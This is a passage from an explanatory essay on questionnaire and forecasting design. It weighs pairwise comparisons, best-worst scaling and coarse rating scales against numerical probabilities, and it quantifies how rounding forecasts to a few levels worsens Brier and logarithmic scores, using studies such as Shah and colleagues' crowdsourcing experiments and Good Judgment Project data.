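Someone who asks Ana about the bridge only once can't add up or average several answers to make up for the detail that a coarse scale loses. The case against two, three or four options is therefore stronger for a single question than the questionnaire results suggest. The main evidence against a 0 to 100 scale is one small drop in test–retest reliability, and Yang and colleagues found the opposite.

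The usual reliability measures also suit beliefs poorly. Alpha counts whatever is specific to one question as error, because a questionnaire is meant to measure the general attitude behind all its questions. But someone asking about the bridge wants to know exactly what is specific to that question. Test–retest reliability similarly counts a changed answer as error, though Ana ought to change hers if the builders find a crack.

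A correlation also doesn't measure whether the numbers are right on average. If Ana adds 20 points to every probability, her answers will correlate perfectly with her real beliefs, but anyone who plans around them will be too optimistic. Researchers can find such errors in forecasts by comparing them with what happens, but they can rarely do this for attitudes or personality. For a single belief, the most useful test would be to randomly assign people to answer the same questions on a five-level scale or from 0 to 100, and then compare the two groups' Brier scores.

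## Are comparisons more consistent than numerical ratings?

A person using a rating scale judges one thing at a time, however many options the scale has. Designers who favour coarse answers often cite evidence that people compare two things more consistently than they rate them with numbers. Much of that evidence comes from seven experiments that Shah and colleagues ran in 2014 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

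### Seven tasks in two versions

Each experiment had 100 participants, who earned 20 cents each. The researchers randomly gave each person one of two versions. In the first, participants answered every question with a number, such as the percentage of a box that a circle filled. In the second, they saw the same questions in pairs and said which had the larger answer.

To analyze both versions the same way, the researchers turned the numbers into comparisons. If a worker gave 30 percent for one circle and 40 percent for the next, they counted her as having picked the second.

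| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, numbers converted | Median time, comparing | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between US cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Frequencies of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
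| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Guessing would be wrong half the time, so people who estimated distances in numbers did little better than guessing, while those who compared distances were right five times out of six. The last two tasks had no true answers, so their "errors" are the share of answers that disagreed with one another. Two people can reasonably disagree about which tagline is more original, and a gap of 2 points between groups of about 50 could easily be chance.

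Numbers could do worse because the people who compared were answering a different question. Someone may have no idea how many miles lie between Boston and Chicago and still know that Los Angeles is further from Boston than Chicago is. This is consistent with the *data processing inequality* in information theory, which states that processing a set of data can't add information about whatever produced it. An order worked out from people's numbers therefore can't contain more information than the numbers themselves, but the inequality doesn't limit comparisons collected as a separate set of answers.

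Differences in how generous or severe the workers were can't explain the gaps, because the researchers compared each worker's numbers only with her own. A worker who overestimated every circle by half would still put them in the same order. The extra errors must come from workers being inconsistent from one question to the next, or from rounding.

Rounding matters because the researchers counted a tie as half an error. The rule is fair, since a guess would be wrong half the time on average, but a worker who can see that one circle is slightly larger may still put both at 20 percent. Shah and colleagues don't report the number of ties. If 24 percent of the converted pairs of circles had been ties (an invented figure), workers would have put only about 8 percent of the other pairs in the wrong order, close to the 6 percent for direct comparisons. Part of the gap could then come from rounding,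 and offering people fewer numbers wouldn't fix that.

The times are also hard to interpret, because Shah and colleagues don't say how many comparisons each worker made. They report that the age comparisons didn't link all ten photographs together, as would happen if workers saw five separate pairs. If so, workers took 6.2 seconds per comparison and 7 seconds per number, a small difference. In the spelling task, people who compared paragraphs took about a quarter as long as those who counted mistakes, so they probably judged without counting.

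### Turning comparisons into a scale

A list of comparisons doesn't show how far apart two items are. Researchers usually estimate this distance with one of two models. In both models, each item has a quality, w, and people sometimes get a comparison wrong.

In the *Thurstone model*, from 1927, a person perceives the difference between two qualities plus some normally distributed noise, and picks whichever item seems better. The probability that she picks item i over item j is

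P(i over j) = Φ( (wᵢ − wⱼ) / σ )

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The *Bradley-Terry-Luce model* uses a logistic curve instead:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(wᵢ − wⱼ) / σ ))

If the difference equals σ, the first formula gives 84 percent and the second gives 73 percent. The gap arises mostly because the two formulas scale σ differently, and the curves nearly coincide once σ is rescaled.

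Both models estimate the distance between two items from how much people disagree when comparing them. If 84 percent of people pick circle A over circle B, the Thurstone model places A one σ above B. If everyone picks A, we can conclude only that A is well above B. Comparisons without noise would give a perfect ranking but no distances.

Neither model can recover an absolute level. Adding 10 to every quality leaves all the differences unchanged, so researchers have to fix the level, usually by setting the average to zero. Comparisons of ages could show that one person looks much older than another without showing whether they are 20 and 40 or 50 and 70.

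### When is one bit enough?

Suppose a designer can afford n answers about d items. She can collect n scores, spread evenly over the items, or n comparisons, spread evenly over all the pairs. Theorem 1 of Shah and colleagues compares the errors she should expect under the Thurstone model, once n is large enough. By "error" it means the average squared error per item that the best possible method would make in the worst case. If scores have noise with standard deviation σ_c, then

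error from scores = σ_c² × d / n

For comparisons with noise σ_o, the theorem gives only a lower and an upper limit:

0.0008 × κ × σ_o² × d / n ≤ error from comparisons ≤ (5 / κ²) × σ_o² × d / n

κ = Φ(2B / σ_o) × (1 − Φ(2B / σ_o))

Here B is the largest absolute value that any item's quality can have. All three expressions contain d / n, so whether to score or compare depends on how noisy the two kinds of answer are and how widely the items differ, not on the number of items or the budget. A comparison yields only one bit, so it has to be precise enough to make up for that.

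The theorem's limits are too far apart to show what ratio of σ_c to σ_o makes comparing better than scoring. κ is largest, at 1/4, when items differ very little compared with the noise. Even then, σ_c must be at least 9 times σ_o before the theorem guarantees that comparing is better, and σ_o must be at least 71 times σ_c before it guarantees that scoring is better. If B and σ_o are both 1, these figures become about 100 and 240. The upper limit also grows without bound as σ_o approaches zero, since comparisons that never go wrong don't show how far apart the items are. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, the later version of the paper, acknowledges that tighter constants would be needed for a sharp boundary.

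A standard large-sample approximation gives a better estimate of the error from comparisons, about 0.79 × σ_o² × d / n when there are many items and they are all close together relative to the noise. Comparisons then have a smaller error than ratings if σ_o is less than about 1.13 times σ_c. When items are far apart, σ_o must be lower still, because a comparison with an obvious answer gives little information about the distance between them.

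The error rates in the seven experiments don't give this ratio directly, because converting two numbers into a comparison combines their noise, making it √2 times as large as the noise in one number. If we treat all the pairs in a task as equally far apart, the error rates imply that σ_o was about 0.83 times σ_c for circles but 1.2 times σ_c for ages. This calculation is rough, but it shows that people can make fewer errors when comparing even if each comparison is noisier than a single number.

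Shah and colleagues also tested the methods directly on three of the tasks. They repeatedly drew five workers from each version and estimated the true values from their answers, using the Thurstone model for comparisons and averages for scores. *Kendall's tau* measures how well the estimated order matches the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Kendall's tau, comparing | Kendall's tau, scoring |
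|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |

Comparisons recovered the order better in all three tasks, but they clearly reduced the squared error only for distances. Before calculating that error, Shah and colleagues rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, as if the designer already knew the smallest and largest true values. This removes the main advantage of numerical estimates, which is that they have units such as miles or mistakes. One wild guess can also distort an average of five numbers, and a median might have done better. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing.

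### Lenient and strict judges

When a designer combines numbers from several people, differences in how they use the scale also matter. Wang and Shah (2019), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine two conference reviewers, one who always gives scores between 0.6 and 1 and one who never scores above 0.4. If they read different papers, the lenient reviewer's paper will always score higher, however bad it is. Their scoring habits don't affect the result if both read both papers and say which is better.

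Subtracting each reviewer's average score would fix this case, but reviewers can differ in more complicated ways. For example, one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 might correspond to another's 0.1 and 0.9. Estimating such differences takes more scores than most reviewers give. John Langford, who was programme chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, tried adjusting scores for differences between reviewers and generally found it harmful. But Graham and colleagues gained a little from adjusting the scores of translation judges, each of whom had scored many sentences.

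Many researchers have concluded that, if they know nothing about people's scoring habits, they should keep only the order of each person's scores. Wang and Shah prove that this throws away useful information. But always trusting the higher score can be no better than tossing a coin. Suppose two papers have true values of 4 and 7, and each of two reviewers reads one of them, assigned at random. The first reviewer would score the papers 1 and 5, and the second would score them 6 and 8. The second reviewer's paper always gets the higher score, by 8 to 1 if it is the better paper and by 6 to 5 if it is the worse one.

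Wang and Shah instead trust the higher score with a probability that depends on the gap, g, between the scores. One version of their rule uses

probability = ½ × (1 + g / (1 + g))

When the scores are 1 and 8, the higher-scored paper is better, and this rule picks it 94 percent of the time. When the scores are 5 and 6, the lower-scored paper is better, and the rule picks it 25 percent of the time. Overall, the rule is right 59 percent of the time. Wang and Shah prove that such a rule always does better than a coin toss, however the reviewers use the scale, if each reviewer gives better papers higher scores and papers are assigned to reviewers at random. But the advantage can be very small, and when reviewers use the scale alike, the rule does worse than picking the paper with the higher score.

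They exclude quick online tasks from their argument because people's hurried ratings may not match the comparisons they would make, so their result doesn't conflict with the seven experiments. It suggests that numerical ratings are worth collecting from people who take their time, as reviewers and forecasters usually do.

### Outrage and dollars

American juries can order a company to pay punitive damages on top of compensation. In one case that reached the Supreme Court, a jury awarded $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages to a man whose BMW had been repainted before it was sold to him as new. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) investigated why such awards vary so much. People eligible for jury service read about personal injury cases and judged how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was, how severely to punish it, or how many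 dollars to award.

In *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) report that their 899 participants largely agreed about outrage and punishment, across differences of sex, race, income, age and education. But the participants' dollar awards were erratic, even when the researchers combined individual answers into simulated juries. The oil company Exxon, which was then fighting a huge punitive award over an oil spill, paid for the study.

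The researchers attribute the disagreement over dollar awards to the lack of an upper limit. People rated outrage and punishment from 0 to 6, so everyone knew what the highest answer meant. With dollars, one juror may consider $100,000 a severe punishment while another has $50 million in mind. Some of the agreement on ratings comes from the scale itself, because two jurors who would award $5 million and $50 million can both answer 6. A few enormous awards account for much of the variation in dollars. Sunstein and colleagues accept that real awards look fairly predictable on a logarithmic scale, but they point out that defendants have to pay the actual dollar amount.

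The study is good evidence for giving a scale a top and a bottom, which a percentage scale already has. It provides little evidence about how many levels to put between them, because the researchers did not also test a scale from 0 to 100. The results give some support for using comparisons, because people agreed more about the order of the cases than about their ratings. People who saw only one case also tended to place it near the middle of the scale, as if they needed other cases to judge it against.

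### The best and worst of four

In *best-worst scaling*, people see several items at once, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. If someone sees A, B, C and D and picks A as best and D as worst, those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. An item's score is the percentage of times people pick it as best minus the percentage of times they pick it as worst.

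Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, used both methods to measure how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases are. For the rating scale, twenty online workers rated each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, workers chose the most positive and most negative terms from sets of four. Each term appeared in eight different sets, and ten workers judged each set. Both methods used the same total number of annotations, counting each rating as one annotation and each pair of best and worst choices also as one.

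The researchers then split the annotations for each method into random halves, calculated scores from each half and correlated them. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30 percent as many annotations. The gap was much larger for positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. These 83 phrases probably differ little in how positive they are, so a little noise can change their order.

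A comparison and a rating don't necessarily take the same amount of work. To reach a correlation of 0.95, Kiritchenko and Mohammad needed either three comparison sets of four terms or ten ratings for each term. With comparisons, workers made six choices and read twelve terms, while with ratings they made ten choices and read ten terms. The researchers leave open which method takes more mental effort, and they don't report how long either took.

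They also had the same workers rate 180 terms twice. In 37 percent of cases the second rating differed from the first, by an average of 1.27 points. They report no such check for best-worst scaling, so this doesn't show that each person's best and worst choices are more consistent. The split halves do show that best-worst scaling gives more reproducible scores than ratings do when many people contribute.

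Those scores depend on the other terms in the list. The average is always zero, because workers pick one best and one worst term from every set. If all 3,207 terms had been compliments, the milder ones would still have received negative scores. A rating of 0, by contrast, means the worker finds the term neutral.

### The cost of comparing pairs

Comparing every pair of those 3,207 terms would take more than five million questions. A designer can ask about far fewer pairs, but the choice of pairs affects how large the errors are. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, the worst designs include a chain, where people compare each item only with its neighbours, and two groups of items with a single link between them. Small errors then add up along the chain or across the link. To keep the same average error when the number of items doubles, a chain requires about eight times as many comparisons,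 while a well-connected network of pairs requires only twice as many. Scoring also requires twice as many judgements.

A designer can save even more if comparisons are *transitive*, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. She can then sort 100 items with about 660 comparisons instead of all 4,950.

Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, tested this on search results. They chose 12 web pages for each of 12 queries, and three online workers judged each page or pair of pages. Workers either gave a page one of three relevance grades, picked the more relevant of two pages, or did the same with the option of calling the pages equivalent.

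| | Three grades | Pairs, no ties | Pairs, ties allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between workers (kappa) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Agreement with trained judges (kappa) | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Average time per judgement | 24 s | 34 s | 32 s |
| Total cost | $9.36 | $62.10 | $76.80 |

The 0.53 figure assumes that workers would agree with the trained judges half the time on pairs the judges graded equal. If that rate were 80 percent, the figure would be 0.63. Either way, people who compared pages agreed much better with the trained judges and with one another.

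But comparing pages took longer than grading them and cost nearly seven times as much. Workers spent about two seconds deciding and most of the remaining time reading, and a pair takes twice as much reading. Hui and Berberich could have bought about 20 grades per page, instead of three, for the price of the comparisons without ties. They didn't test whether 20 grades would have ranked the pages as well as the comparisons did.

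When Hui and Berberich had workers choose the more relevant of two pages, without allowing ties, 96 percent of all sets of three pages were transitive. Random choices would make 75 percent of sets transitive, but 96 percent is good enough for sorting. It is also close to the 99 percent that other researchers found for trained judges, although Hui and Berberich combined answers from different people, who might have disagreed about what makes a page relevant.

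With ties allowed, only 75 percent of the sets were transitive, and among sets with two or more ties, only 32 percent were. People can have good reasons for giving intransitive answers. If A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, someone may call each pair equivalent and still see a clear difference between A and C. A designer who assumes that ties are transitive will therefore treat some items as equal when people can tell them apart.

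### Choosing and pricing

People's comparisons can also conflict systematically with the numbers they give. In an experiment published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern called *preference reversal*.

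Suppose one bet gives a 90 percent chance of winning $10 and another a 10 percent chance of winning $85. Someone choosing between them may look first at the chance of winning and take the $10 bet. When she has to price each bet in dollars, she may start from the prize, adjust too little for the odds, and put a higher price on the $85 bet. She might do both every time, in which case asking again wouldn't remove the conflict.

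Consistent comparisons therefore do not necessarily reflect what a person thinks more accurately than numbers do. With bets, neither answer may be objectively right. Beliefs are easier to check, because a researcher can test whether people's comparisons or their numbers better match what happens.

### Ignoring the strength of a preference

Researchers can also ask people how much better one item is than the other, for example "slightly" or "much". In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove that a ranking can improve when researchers ignore these degrees and use only which item each person preferred.

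Suppose three people find A slightly better than B, and a fourth finds B much better. If "slightly" counts as 1 and "much" as 4, B wins by four points to three. If we count only which option each person prefers, A wins by three votes to one. Counting only preferences is safer when most strong answers are noise.

The proof has several conditions. There are no ties, the researcher simply adds up the answers, and there are enough comparisons, with no general figure for how many that is. The most important condition is the model of how people answer. If γ is the true difference between two items, the probability of an answer of strength k in favour of the first item is

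P(k) = exp( φ(γ) + ψ(k) ) / constant

and for the second item φ(−γ) replaces φ(γ). The function φ increases with γ, so the better item wins more often. But strength appears only in ψ, which has nothing to do with γ. If "much better" makes up a quarter of the wins of a slightly better item, it also makes up a quarter of the wins of a far better one. The model thus assumes that the strength of an answer says nothing about the size of the difference once we know which item won.

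Under that assumption, we would expect ignoring strength to help. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because adding up the grades is not the best method here. The best method for graded answers is never worse than the best method for plain ones, since someone who has the strengths can always ignore them.

Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on real film ratings, where the model may not hold. They took pairs of films that the same people had rated from 1 to 5, used 70 percent of the rating differences to decide which film was better, and tried to predict which film the remaining people preferred. Counting how many people preferred each film predicted this better than adding up the rating differences. But the test also counted preferences, which favours a method that does the same. The study gives good reason not to treat the gaps between ratings as exact, but where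 strong preferences do reflect large differences, ignoring the size of the gaps could make a ranking worse.

### Do ordered categories share the advantage?

Shah and Zhou cite the consistency of comparisons as a reason to ask workers for a level of confidence. That would make sense if comparisons were more consistent because they have few possible answers. But in the experiments with words and web pages, people who rated single items in ordered categories gave less reproducible or less consistent answers than people who compared items, whether they had nine categories (Kiritchenko and Mohammad) or only three (Hui and Berberich).

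Hui and Berberich's results with a tie option suggest why. To call two pages equivalent, a worker has to decide how small a difference is too small to count, and she has only her own standard for that. Workers agreed on which pairs were ties little more than they would have by chance (kappa = 0.07). Someone choosing between "moderately sure" and "absolutely sure" also has to rely on her own standard for where one ends and the other begins.

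Designers can make such standards less private by giving examples. Kiritchenko and Mohammad gave workers sample words for the ends and middle of the rating scale, but best-worst scaling still produced more reproducible scores than the ratings did. Sunstein and colleagues suggest going further with juries, by having them rank their case among a fixed set of other cases. Those cases would replace the numbers on the scale, so jurors would place their own case by comparison.

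## How much accuracy is lost when a probability is rounded?

Researchers can check forecasts of events against what happens, so they can measure how much accuracy coarse answers lose as well as how consistent they are. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the average loss of accuracy from rounding follows from the definition of the Brier score.

### The cost for a calibrated forecaster

Suppose Ana's belief is p, and events to which she gives this probability really do happen with frequency p. She reports q. She scores (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so her expected score is

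p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is Ana's expected score if she reports p itself. The second is the penalty for reporting q instead. If she believes 63 percent and ticks "likely", which the asker reads as 70 percent, the penalty is 0.07² = 0.0049, which raises her expected score from 0.2331 to 0.2380. Rounding to 60 percent would have added only 0.0009.

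With K equal levels, the midpoint is never more than 1/(2K) away from the belief. If beliefs are spread evenly over the scale, the squared difference averages 1/(12K²), so doubling the number of levels cuts the cost to a quarter. Without rounding, the average score for such beliefs is 1/6, or 0.167. The cost is very different for someone who rightly believes that an event has a 2 percent chance, and who would score 0.0196 on average without rounding:

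| Equal levels | Average cost, beliefs spread evenly | Increase in score | Cost for a belief of 2 percent | Increase in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0208 | 12.5% | 0.0529 | 270% |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 5.6% | 0.0215 | 110% |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 2.0% | 0.0064 | 33% |
| 7 | 0.0017 | 1.0% | 0.0026 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.5% | 0.0009 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 0.1% | 0.00003 | 0.1% |

The asker can sometimes recover part of the loss by reading a level as something other than its midpoint. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) splits the average Brier score of a forecaster with five levels into three parts. *Uncertainty* depends on how often the events happen overall, which the forecaster can't change. *Reliability* measures the gap between the number assigned to each level and how often events in that level happen. *Resolution* measures how much those frequencies differ from the overall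 frequency. If events in the "likely" level happen 64 percent of the time, reading the level as 64 instead of 70 improves reliability and lowers the average score for that level by 0.0036. But if half the events in the level have a 62 percent chance and half have a 78 percent chance, no single number can distinguish them, and the average loss is at least 0.08² = 0.0064.

Rounding can also improve the score of someone who is badly calibrated. If the events that Ana puts at 63 percent happen 70 percent of the time, moving her answer to 70 removes her error. This takes some luck, because the level nearest her answer must also be closer to the true frequency.

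### Small probabilities

When a probability is close to zero, an error can matter a great deal but barely change the Brier score. Suppose a bridge has a 0.1 percent chance of collapsing next year and an engineer reports 1 percent. Her expected Brier score rises by 0.009², or about 0.00008, which is less than a tenth of the increase when Ana says 60 percent instead of 63. But the engineer's estimate is ten times too high. If a collapse would cost $100 million, the expected cost is $1 million at a 1 percent risk and $100,000 at a 0.1 percent risk, so spending $500,000 to prevent it makes sense only at the higher risk.

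The *logarithmic score* is more sensitive here. It penalises a forecaster by −ln(q), where q is the probability she gave to what actually happened. The engineer's expected logarithmic penalty rises by 85 percent, from 0.0079 to 0.0146, while her expected Brier score rises by 8 percent. MacKay shows that a small error raises the expected penalty by about half the error's square times a factor that depends on the scoring rule. This factor is always 2 for the Brier score and 1 / (p × (1 − p)) for the logarithmic score, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point raises the expected logarithmic penalty by nearly 13 times as much at 2 percent as at 50 percent.

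If the engineer rounds 0.1 percent down to 0, her expected Brier score rises by only one millionth. Under the logarithmic score, however, her penalty is infinite if the bridge collapses, so even whole percentages are too coarse for risks like this one. MacKay compares this penalty to the ruin of a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome. Statisticians' advice never to give a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is called Cromwell's rule.

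### How much noise must a coarse question remove?

So far we have assumed that people report their beliefs without noise. Suppose instead that Ana's numerical answers vary around her belief with a standard deviation of σ. This adds σ² to her expected Brier score. If a coarse question reduces the noise to σ_c, she pays for the remaining noise and for the rounding. Leaving aside the ends of the scale, the two costs simply add up when beliefs are spread evenly, so the coarse question gives better scores only if

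σ_c² + 1 / (12K²) < σ²

With five levels and σ = 0.10, σ_c² has to be below 0.0100 − 0.0033 = 0.0067, so the noise must fall from 10 points to less than about 8.2. Here is the same calculation for other cases:

| Equal levels | Noise must fall from 5 points to | From 10 points to | From 20 points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | impossible | impossible | 13.8 |
| 3 | impossible | 2.7 | 17.5 |
| 5 | impossible | 8.2 | 19.1 |
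| 7 | 2.8 | 9.1 | 19.6 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 9.6 | 19.8 |

"Impossible" means that rounding alone reduces accuracy more than all the noise does. Two or three levels can therefore only help people whose answers are very noisy, or who become much steadier when they see fewer options. With seven or ten levels, rounding loses so little accuracy that a modest reduction in noise would make up for it, at least if the numerical answers vary by 10 points or more.

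Any noise in Ana's belief would remain, though. Suppose her 10 points of noise combine 8 points from thinking and 6 from answering (8² + 6² = 10²). Asking her to choose among five levels would have to remove practically all of the answering noise just to offset the rounding error. That reduction has to come from how people answer, because numerical answers can be rounded afterwards.

### Averaging several people's answers

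Rounding does less harm when the asker averages many answers, provided that people disagree enough. Suppose a group's beliefs about the bridge are normally distributed around 63 percent, and everyone ticks one of five equal levels. The asker reads each level as its midpoint and takes the average:

| Standard deviation of people's beliefs | Average of a large group's answers |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 70.0 |
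| 2 points | 68.7 |
| 5 points | 64.5 |
| 10 points | 63.0 |

If everyone believes 63 percent, they all tick "likely" and the average is 7 points too high, however many people answer. If their beliefs instead average 63 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points, many tick the level below and a few the level above, which brings the average back to 63. Engineers sometimes add noise to a signal before rounding it for this reason. When the standard deviation is at least half the width of a level, the error in the average is less than a tenth of a point, except near the ends of the scale.

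Each coarse answer still varies more than a numerical one, so the asker needs more of them to get an equally steady average. If beliefs vary by 10 points, she needs about four people using five levels to match three people giving numbers. That is a small increase if answers are easy to collect, and it helps to explain why three levels worked about as well as a slider when Roitero and colleagues averaged ten workers per statement.

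MacKay points out that the average of a group's forecasts scores better than its members do on average. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors they share. People share rounding errors when they agree closely, as good forecasters often do on easy questions, and when their estimates are at the ends of the scale. If everyone thinks an event has a chance of between 1 and 4 percent, they all tick the lowest of five levels and the average is 10 percent.

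### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

The largest test of rounding uses records from the Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers forecast world events from 2011 to 2015 for tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project asked for probabilities to two decimal places. Participants knew the project would grade them by Brier score, and a leaderboard showed the 20 best.

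Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 of these forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its level and calculated the percentage by which this raised the group's average Brier score on each question. They did this for two, three and seven equal levels, and for the seven unequal levels that US intelligence agencies officially use. The table gives the mean increase across questions, with the median in brackets. *Superforecasters* are people whom the project ranked in the top 2 percent in a given year.

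| Group | Average Brier score | 2 levels | 3 levels | 7 equal levels | 7 official levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 31.4% (22.1) | 11.8% (7.3) | 1.9% (1.2) | 0.7% (0.9) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 15.0% (9.9) | 5.9% (3.6) | 0.5% (0.2) | 0.5% (0.6) |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 48.6% (30.1) | 17.8% (11.0) | 3.3% (2.4) | 0.8% (0.9) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 562% (141.7) | 236% (54.7) | 40.4% (10.2) | 6.1% (1.7) |

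Rounding to two or three levels made every group's forecasts clearly less accurate. With seven levels, the losses were small for everyone except the superforecasters. The mean loss across all forecasters was 1.9 percent, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, although the median loss is. The losses for untrained people were close to what the formula gives for calibrated people with evenly spread beliefs, which is 12.5, 5.6 and 1.0 percent for two, three and seven levels. This may be partly a coincidence, because the untrained people's beliefs were neither calibrated nor evenly spread.

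The official scale has narrow levels at the ends (0 to 5 and 95 to 100 percent) and wider ones in between, such as 20 to 45. If beliefs were spread evenly, rounding to these levels would worsen scores by 0.0033 on average, about twice the loss from seven equal levels and about the same as from five. The scale did better here because so many forecasts were extreme, including 19 percent that were exactly 0 or 100. The narrow levels at the ends preserve more accuracy, but the wider ones lose more. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), an earlier draft of the study with 288 questions, reports that the official levels made scores worse on 72 percent of the questions, compared with 68 percent for seven equal levels.

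Friedman and colleagues also assigned each level the average of its forecasts instead of its midpoint, and their conclusions held. According to the draft, this reduced the losses in accuracy for most groups but did not eliminate them.

They then examined each part of the scale separately, using seven equal levels. Rounding made superforecasters less accurate at every level, with mean losses ranging from 1.8 percent for forecasts near 50 percent to 86 percent for forecasts in the lowest and highest levels. For all participants together, rounding these extreme forecasts worsened the Brier score by 3.4 percent on average but slightly improved it on the typical question, and it improved the typical logarithmic score by 7.5 percent. Some people had evidently been far too confident, and rounding their 0 up to 7 percent reduced the penalty when they were wrong. An asker could get the same benefit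 by correcting overconfident numbers, without merging good forecasters' 1 percent and 13 percent into one level.

### Why the superforecasters' losses look so large

Much of the superforecasters' 562 percent loss from rounding comes from averaging percentages. Suppose superforecasters all give 2 percent on each of twenty questions, and one of the twenty events happens. Rounding to seven equal levels changes each 2 to 7.1. On the nineteen questions where nothing happens, their Brier score rises from 0.0004 to 0.0051, an increase of almost 1,200 percent. On the twentieth, it falls from 0.960 to 0.862, a decrease of 10 percent. These percentage changes average to an increase of about 1,100 percent. But their average Brier score improves slightly, from 0.0484 to 0.0480, because 5 percent of the events happened and 7.1 is closer to 5 than 2 is.

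The Brier score rewards honest probabilities only when we average the scores themselves. As MacKay notes, a nonlinear function of such a score generally loses this property, and a percentage change is one example. Friedman and colleagues average over people and days within each question before they calculate the percentages, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it when nearly everyone agrees. The medians don't solve it either, because the likelier outcome happens on most questions, and rounding towards the middle then worsens the score of a forecaster who confidently predicted it.

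The draft shows how much the easiest forecasts contribute. When superforecasters gave an event at most a 5 percent chance within two weeks of the question closing, rounding to seven equal levels raised their score by a mean of 6,512 percent. Leaving such forecasts out, and then keeping only those made at least 83 days before closing, gives much smaller losses:

| Superforecasters' mean loss in the draft | 2 levels | 3 levels | 7 equal levels | 7 official levels |
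|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts | 521% | 220% | 37.7% | 6.0% |
| Without the easiest | 330% | 135% | 22.3% | 6.0% |
| At least 83 days ahead | 162% | 61% | 10.3% | 1.3% |

Rounding moves a forecast by at most half the width of a level, so with K levels it can raise a calibrated person's expected score by at most 1/(4K²). That limit is 0.0625 for two levels, 0.0278 for three and 0.0051 for seven, or 67, 30 and 5.5 percent of the superforecasters' average score of 0.093. The true losses could be slightly larger if the superforecasters were imperfectly calibrated, but they would still be far below 562 percent.

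Rounding to two or three levels would lose much of the accuracy that distinguishes good forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites Brier scores from October 2025 of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. Rounding to two levels would raise a calibrated forecaster's Brier score by about as much as that gap of 0.020, if her beliefs were evenly spread. Rounding to seven equal levels would raise it by less than a tenth of the gap.

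### How many levels can a forecaster use?

In the Good Judgment Project's data, 49 percent of forecasts were multiples of 10 and another 25 percent were other multiples of 5. About a quarter were not multiples of 5, a far larger share than in household surveys. According to the draft, participants were especially willing to give fine-grained answers near zero.

According to Collins, in *Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in their book on the project that people who stick to multiples of 10 are less accurate than people who use multiples of 5, who are in turn less accurate than people who use single percentage points. This may only be because careful people both forecast better and choose finer numbers. Friedman and colleagues found that people who avoided multiples of 10 lost no more from rounding than others with similar Brier scores.

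Friedman and colleagues estimated how finely each person could usefully forecast. They rounded the person's forecasts to two levels, then three, then four, and so on, testing each time whether the rounded forecasts scored significantly worse than the originals. The smallest number of levels that did not significantly worsen the score was the person's number of usable *bins*. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins. In the draft, the average for all 1,714 participants was 3.8.

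People randomly assigned to an hour of training in probability had about 0.7 more usable bins than otherwise similar people, and those randomly assigned to work in groups had about 0.4 more. Education, numeracy and scores on reasoning tests made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill.

These numbers depend partly on how much data each person provided, so they can't be read as counts of the levels of probability in people's heads. Rounding to the nearest 10 percentage points worsens a calibrated forecaster's score by 0.0008 on average, but on any one event it may raise or lower her score by several times as much, depending on the outcome. If her probabilities are evenly spread, a simple comparison of average scores would need about 3,200 independent events for the average loss to reach two standard errors. The average participant in the draft had answered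 93 questions. Friedman and colleagues found that people who answered more questions had more usable bins, but say they can't tell how much of this comes from experience and how much from the larger sample.

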